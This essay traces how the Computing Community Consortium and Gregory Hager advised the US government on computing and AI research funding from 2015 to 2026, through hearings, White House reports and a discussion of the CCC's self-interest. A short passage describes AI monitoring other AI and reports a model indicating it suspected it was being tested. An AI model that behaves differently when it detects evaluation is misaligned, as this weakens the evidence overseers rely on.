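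AAAI took both positions in its October 2018 comments to the government, which appear in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). The association said, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold research back. It also said that research to make AI methods safer was "urgently needed", and asked the government to create and fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

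AAAI's reasons were speed and scale, since an autonomous system can make decisions faster, and in more places, than people can check them. The association gave the example of high-speed trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" to decide first, and suggested that the government consider limits on speed and scale in some settings. It also noted that a proof about a system may no longer hold if the system keeps learning after its release. One remedy it proposed was to have AI monitor other AI systems and shut them down safely if they behave dangerously, though this works only if the monitor is itself reliable.

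Computer security offers some evidence on how long such research takes. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026), a CCC paper dated December 2025, describes a 2003 conference where leading researchers set four goals for trustworthy computing. One was to end denial-of-service attacks within ten years. These attacks disable a website or network by flooding it with traffic. According to a 2025 retrospective, the field had made considerable progress but had not met its goals. Researchers had underestimated how fast technology would change and how capable attackers would become. AI safety may turn out to be easier, but this record gives reason to doubt that such problems can be solved quickly once they become pressing.

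### How the CCC's emphasis changed

After the roadmap, the CCC published more about harm. In *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (2020), Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues wrote that AI researchers had focused on what they could build and how, and had paid too little attention to privacy, bias and manipulation. They wanted computer scientists to also ask whether they should build a given system. To make that a habit, they proposed large research centers led jointly by people from computing, the humanities and the social sciences. Vallor had asked OSTP for something similar in 2016.

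The change is clearest in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), which argues that many harms are "willfully unforeseen" because a proper analysis would have revealed them and nobody did one. One example is the self-driving car, which may use less energy per mile but could raise total emissions if people drive more. The CCC's 2015 paper on transportation left out this possibility.

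Bliss and colleagues want designers to deal with harm before releasing a system, especially since AI has "the potential for catastrophic risk". They cite a 2002 federal report's finding that fixing a software error after release costs 30 times as much as fixing it during design. That figure is about ordinary software, so it supports the general principle but is weak evidence of the cost of waiting with AI. They also quote a warning from a 1972 Air Force report on computer security that engineers have no simple way to secure a system later if they didn't design it to be secure from the beginning.

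By the end of 2025 the CCC was also willing to discuss superintelligence as a research subject. Regli and colleagues say that questions about it and about artificial general intelligence could lead to "more specific and achievable grand challenges" for computing, but they don't propose one. They want a challenge to meet an important need, be ambitious but barely feasible, draw on several fields, and allow researchers to measure progress. Long-term safety easily meets most of these conditions, but progress would be hard to measure. Regli and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to measure AI systems.

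### Where the disagreement stands

Forecasts that very capable systems were far off have proved too cautious. In 2019, Gil and Selman set a goal of building, by about 2034, a system that could read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare new teaching material for individual students. Ordinary language models can do this in 2026. Gil and Selman also described the personal assistants of the time as unable to hold a conversation that builds on what came before, which any current chatbot can do. People still disagree about how much further AI will go and when, but safety researchers can't safely assume that they have until 2039.

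It is harder to say whether work on present systems will help with later ones. AAAI thought it would, because it considered losing control of an AI system "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous machine. The problems described in the white paper partly support this view, since today's models still learn from more data than anyone can check and still meet situations their makers didn't foresee.

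But a capable AI system, unlike an elevator, might behave better because an inspector is watching. The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 described cases in which the model said it thought it was being tested. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the system can recognize the test. Defenses against corrupted data, and limits that hold whatever the system is trying to do, seem more likely to remain useful than methods that rely on observing its behavior in tests.

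Researchers who start early can also prepare for the wrong future. Bliss and colleagues give the example of MS-DOS, an operating system from the early 1980s whose designers expected one person to use one isolated computer. It became unsuitable once people connected their computers to networks. Bliss and colleagues use the example to urge designers to think further ahead, but it also suggests that some safety research will have to wait until researchers can see what the systems are like.

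There is little evidence that attention to long-term safety takes away from research on present uses. Gil and Selman asked for money for both, and so did AAAI. Bliss and colleagues describe the opposite bias from the one that worried Hager in 2017. Companies reward employees for writing code and for its benefits to their own team, and universities reward publications and grants, so few people have a reason to spend time on what could go wrong.

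Work for social good is hard to fund. At a CCC panel in February 2026, Carla Gomes of Cornell University said that it was easier to get funding to study birds than to address social issues (Griffin, 2026, *Shaping the Future of AI's Impact on Society*). Gomes got around this by adapting models built for tracking bird migration to other tasks, such as mapping poverty. Griffin's account doesn't blame safety research for the shortage of funding.

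Some research would serve both purposes. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the same panel that current tests of AI often measure narrow skills and are a poor guide to whether a system is safe or reliable in use. Tabassi suggested a national infrastructure for evaluating AI. A hospital could use it to find out whether a warning score helps patients, and a government could use it to check a powerful new model before release. The hospital and the government would need different tests, and the government's would have to allow for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

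## How computing researchers should deal with government

On October 28, 2015, Hager testified about NITRD before a subcommittee of the House science committee. He was still the CCC's chair, but he was there to present the review of NITRD that he and Susan Graham had led for PCAST. NITRD coordinated almost $4 billion of federal computing research under a 1991 law. The House had tried to update that law in each of the last three Congresses, but each attempt had died in the Senate, according to the Computing Research Association's *House Science Committee Reviews Federal IT Research* (2015). Hager's testimony, his written answers to members' questions and his later slides about the day show how he thought researchers should make their case to politicians.

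### The 2015 review

Hager and Graham's working group, seven people from universities and industry, chose eight areas of research. Hager explained the choice in written answers printed with the House Science Committee's transcript, *A Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development* (2017). He wrote that cybersecurity and health were among the country's most important priorities, and that data-intensive computing and computing in the physical world, which includes robots and self-driving cars, were changing quickly. The group included privacy and "cyber-human systems", in which people and computers work together or affect each other, because companies were often releasing technology before scientists had worked out its basic principles or its risks. The last two areas, very powerful computers and foundational research, supported all the others.

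*Testimony of Dr. Gregory D. Hager* (2015), Hager's written statement, mentioned AI by name once, in a list of foundational subjects that also included networking and computer architecture. Hager did not treat AI as a separate area, and he placed research on neural networks under data. Within a year, the government published a separate research plan for AI.

On privacy, the group wanted technology that protects people without leaving the work to them. It asked for research on what people mean by "privacy", and on ways to track how organizations use personal data and check automatically that they follow the rules. It also wanted methods for using private data without disclosing it, for catching leaks as they happen, and for helping engineers who aren't privacy experts build systems that protect it. Computer scientists would need to work with legal scholars and social scientists on this research,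 which was meant to guide regulations as well as design.

The questions about people and computers were broader and included how computer-based teaching works for different social and economic groups, how social media affects people's thinking, and how "smart" products influence their users. Federal agencies coordinated their research well in a few of these fields but only sporadically in others, such as social computing and human-robot interaction. The group recommended that NSF keep broadening its support.

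Hager and Graham's group also gave advice on NITRD itself, which was more bureaucratic and easier to act on. Agencies reported their spending in categories that had barely changed since 1995. The government had a National Robotics Initiative, for instance, but no natural way to add up what it spent on robotics. The group proposed eight new categories, starting with the 2017 budget, and a review of them every five or six years. It also found that hardly anyone understood how NITRD created or closed the groups in which officials from different agencies met. It wanted a stated purpose for each type of group and a regular decision on whether to continue, change or end each group.

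Hager said the most important recommendation was the reorganization, because NITRD could do it fairly quickly and would then be better at promoting the others. He also pointed out that most officials in these groups volunteered their time, and that some of their managers didn't count the work as part of their jobs.

### Preparing for the hearing

Hager's slides, *Subcommittee on Research and Technology Hearing*, began with the political setting. NSF's computing directorate had funded "Truthy", a study of how ideas spread on social media, and conservative critics had attacked it as government monitoring of political speech. Hager described NSF's social science directorate as "under siege". Earlier reviews of NITRD had gone "relatively unnoticed", so he saw the hearing as a chance to make the case for computing, though nobody from industry would be there to help. He hoped for a friendly hearing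 without Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee.

He planned to present computing research as a broad field tied to national priorities, and then to argue for reorganizing NITRD to match. According to a note on the same slide, his remarks tended to stress the value of working with social scientists. This carried some risk, because politicians were attacking the researchers he was recommending as partners. He didn't mention Truthy, and he reduced the risk by tying social science to subjects the members already cared about. On cybersecurity, for example, he told them that PCAST wanted behavioral and social scientists to help work out how to build trustworthy systems.

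Smith came after all, and spoke warmly about cybersecurity, jobs and a supercomputer in Texas. The other members were friendly too, and asked about supercomputers, education, duplicated research and how to involve industry. They asked nothing about privacy or the social sciences, either aloud or in the written questions they sent Hager. Social science came up in the discussion only when Edward Seidel, who ran a supercomputing center in Illinois, mentioned how much computing time the field was using. Hager's emphasis caused no trouble, and there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

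Hager had less to offer on a problem that worried Daniel Lipinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who thought the bill kept failing in the Senate partly because companies hadn't spoken up for the program. Hager told the subcommittee that universities and industry had a great deal of contact "at the grassroots level", through students who moved between them and CCC workshops, which always included people from companies. But Lipinski needed executives who would defend federal research in public.

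### Who should set the priorities

After the hearing, Barbara Comstock, who chaired the subcommittee, asked where Congress should spend its computing research money when budgets were tight. Hager wrote back that "top down" decisions might cause more inefficiency than benefit. He said Congress should let the agencies "set their own priorities" and keep a broad program, according to the House Science Committee. He put the same passage in his slides.

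His reasons included a shortage of money, which was already so severe that some NSF and National Institutes of Health programs funded fewer than one proposal in ten. This wasted the time of everyone who wrote or reviewed the rejected proposals, and it drove young researchers away. He also said the United States had fallen to tenth among developed countries in research spending as a share of the economy. Sudden changes of direction were disruptive too, because a researcher often needs two to four years of training to contribute at the leading edge of a new field. Hager therefore warned against moving too much money into cybersecurity after a bad year for attacks, unless Congress provided new funds.

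The argument about training is a good one, because a Congress that reacts to each year's headlines would keep paying people to start over. But leaving the choice to agencies isn't neutral, because it moves decisions from elected members to officials whom the CCC exists to advise. Hager's own review listed what each agency should fund. When Comstock asked where NITRD could save money, Hager suggested cutting grant paperwork and didn't name any research the government could do without.

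### The White House reports of 2016

In June 2016, OSTP's request for information on AI gave researchers another way to reach government. The CCC responded, and Wright referred readers to that response for the outcomes of that month's social good workshop.

Two federal reports followed in October. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, made 23 recommendations on subjects including regulation, the economy and fairness. In *White House OSTP Report* (2016), Hager and the CCC's staff picked out five for computing researchers. These included making data for training AI systems openly available, helping agencies use AI, and prioritizing basic and long-term research. None of the five was about jobs, and the only one that touched on ethics was that institutions should consider whether and how they could use AI responsibly for society's benefit.

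The second was a plan for federal AI research, written by a NITRD task force. Wright, Hager and Mynatt (2016), in *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference*, noted that it got less press and listed its seven strategies:

- invest in long-term research
- develop ways for people and AI to work together
- study the ethical, legal and social implications
- make AI systems safe and secure
- build shared datasets and places to test systems
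- create standards and benchmarks
- find out what AI workforce the country needs

The plan also recommended a study of the workforce and a framework for carrying out the first six strategies. Wright and colleagues mostly quoted the plan without comment.

The third report, on automation and the economy, which the White House published in December, warned that AI could disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. It proposed investing in AI, training people for future jobs, and helping workers through the change so that they share in the gains. In their post on the report, *White House Report on AI, Automation, and the Economy*, Hager and Drobnis (2017) told computing researchers that the part about investment was particularly relevant to them, but that they should read the whole report, not just that part. They thought the field had a duty to be "part of the conversation" on economics,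 ethics and fairness while it was still developing the technology.

That was good advice, and Hager's October post had not followed it. The advice also went further than his testimony to Congress, where he had presented social questions mainly as subjects for research. Now he was asking researchers to join a public argument about who gains and who loses. Hager and Drobnis gave three symposia as examples of taking part, but they didn't say what a computer scientist could add to the argument, or what researchers should do if a fair policy meant less money or slower progress for their own field.

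### An interested party

An obvious reason to distrust the CCC's advice is that its council members, like the consortium itself, depend on federal money. They advise the government to spend more on computing research and to let agencies they work closely with decide how to spend it. Even sincere members are likely to overrate the importance of a subject they have spent their careers on, and none has a professional reason to argue that the money would do more good in nursing or public transportation.

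In an answer to Comstock, Hager wrote that "nearly any area of computing research could contribute in some way" to cybersecurity, and that security could therefore serve as "a motivating application" for many of them. He was probably right, but the same reasoning makes almost any public worry, from hackers to lost jobs, a reason to fund computer science, and it is hard to think of one that would be a reason to fund less of it.

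Endorsements from other computing organizations don't help much. When the CCC commented on the federal AI plan, AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM, which together represented more than 100,000 computing professionals, supported its comments in their *RFI Response* (2018). The CRA is the CCC's own parent body. The CCC has also joined the CRA's Government Affairs Committee in advising NSF on a roadmap that will help determine which research one of its directorates funds, according to the Computing Research Association's *CCC Responds to the Community*.

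The objection also concerns expertise. A computer scientist can estimate how often a risk score will wrongly flag a police officer, but has no special authority on how many wrong flags are acceptable. If researchers speak as experts on such questions, officials may give their opinions too much weight and hear less from the people affected. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a collection of public responses, includes a few lines from someone who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" and feared that AI research would automate one of the country's most common jobs. It also includes a long submission from Microsoft, which had less to lose than the driver and much more access, since its researchers had spoken at OSTP's workshops and helped organize one. Microsoft conceded that computer scientists normally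 care most about speed, efficiency and accuracy, while social scientists and humanists care more about what technology does to people.

In the CCC's defense, it has never hidden its interest. Hager told the committee in his written testimony that he chaired the CCC and that it was a partnership with NSF. Having an interest doesn't make the CCC wrong, and Hager offered evidence, a National Research Council chart that traced billion-dollar industries back to years of university research. The chart is persuasive about the successes, but it leaves out research that led nowhere and can't show what companies would have done on their own. Hager also argued that few companies still had research laboratories, so universities had to do both short-term and long-term work. That argument was already weak in the case of AI, since he also testified that companies increasingly held the large datasets and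 computing systems that academic researchers needed.

The defense is stronger on expertise. In their response to OSTP, Erin Hahn and two colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory gave an example from the law of negligence. A manufacturer must warn customers about risks it can foresee, but an AI system may behave in ways its makers can't foresee. The usual rule doesn't work then. Lawmakers need engineers to tell them whether and when that will happen, but not to decide who should pay for the damage. Hahn and colleagues also wrote that developers have an opportunity to "shape public perceptions", and with them law and policy, which is closer to persuasion than to advice.

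Hager sometimes stayed within this limit. When Lipinski asked whether NITRD should coordinate more closely with the government's science committees, Hager saw value in more discussion between them but said his group had not studied the question, so he couldn't give "authoritative advice". He and Drobnis also asked researchers to join a debate rather than settle it. Computer scientists do have a place in that debate, but their advice on how much to spend on computer science, and on who should choose the projects, needs support from people who don't stand to gain.

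### Influence and agreement

Even when the government does what the CCC recommended, the CCC may have had little influence on the decision. For example, the first October report favored basic and long-term AI research, but Google had also asked OSTP for federal support of "long-term fundamental research", and the Future of Life Institute wanted more money for safety research. OSTP would have heard the case for research funding without the CCC.

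Better evidence of the CCC's influence would be a federal document that cites the CCC for a particular decision or repeats wording the CCC used first. A draft that officials changed after the CCC commented on it would be better still. Unusual proposals are the easiest to trace. For example, the Future of Life Institute suggested that funders spend at least 5 percent of their AI money on making systems safe, robust and understandable. None of the seven strategies in the federal plan includes that figure, but if one had, the figure would have had few likely sources.

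By these standards, the 2015 review of NITRD had the clearest effect. It made specific proposals with a date attached, and Keith Marzullo, who ran NITRD's coordination office, told the subcommittee that he supported all of PCAST's recommendations and that "we are acting on them". But Hager was speaking for PCAST, which officially advised the president, so the review shows his influence while he chaired the CCC rather than the influence of the CCC itself.

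The evidence from 2016 is harder to interpret. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the first October report refers to OSTP's five workshops, and Hager pointed out that it highlighted all four themes of the workshop on social good. But OSTP's staff had helped organize that workshop, so the themes may have come from OSTP. Individual researchers also reached the government by several routes. Horvitz gave a keynote at the social good workshop and a talk at a technical meeting before the workshop on safety and control, and Microsoft's response to OSTP then described that talk at length. If one of his ideas had appeared in a federal plan, nobody could have told which route it took.

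### Hager at the National Science Foundation

In June 2024, Hager took over NSF's computing directorate, becoming one of the officials he had once asked Congress not to interfere with. In *Farewell Message* (2025), he announced that he would step down on May 9 and return to Johns Hopkins, and that Ellen Zegura, who ran one of the directorate's divisions, would temporarily replace him.

Hager gave no reason for leaving and criticized nobody. He acknowledged "significant changes across NSF" and the uncertainty they brought. A week before his departure, the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. He advised researchers to keep working together to explain the importance of computing research and education, which he said were central to many of the nation's needs. This was much the same as his plan for the 2015 hearing. His other advice from that year, to protect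 agencies' priorities from Congress, suited 2025 less well because the threat now came from the executive branch, to which NSF belongs.

The CCC kept up its contacts in Washington after Hager left. It says it held a two-day symposium there a week later for researchers, federal officials and people from civil society.

The CRA had meanwhile advised the new administration on its AI Action Plan. The government had asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", a narrower question than OSTP's in 2016, which had covered the public good, safety and the effects on society. The CRA submitted its reply, *CRA's Response to the Request for Information* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025), on March 14. Rayid Ghani, who had co-written the social good report with Hager, was a co-author, and members of the CCC's council contributed. The government received 8,755 responses, including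 submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the Computing Research Association's *CRA Responds to White House Request for Information*. That was about 54 times as many as in 2016, which makes it much harder to trace any policy to a single response.

The CCC's own funding survived, with NSF's renewal in August 2026.
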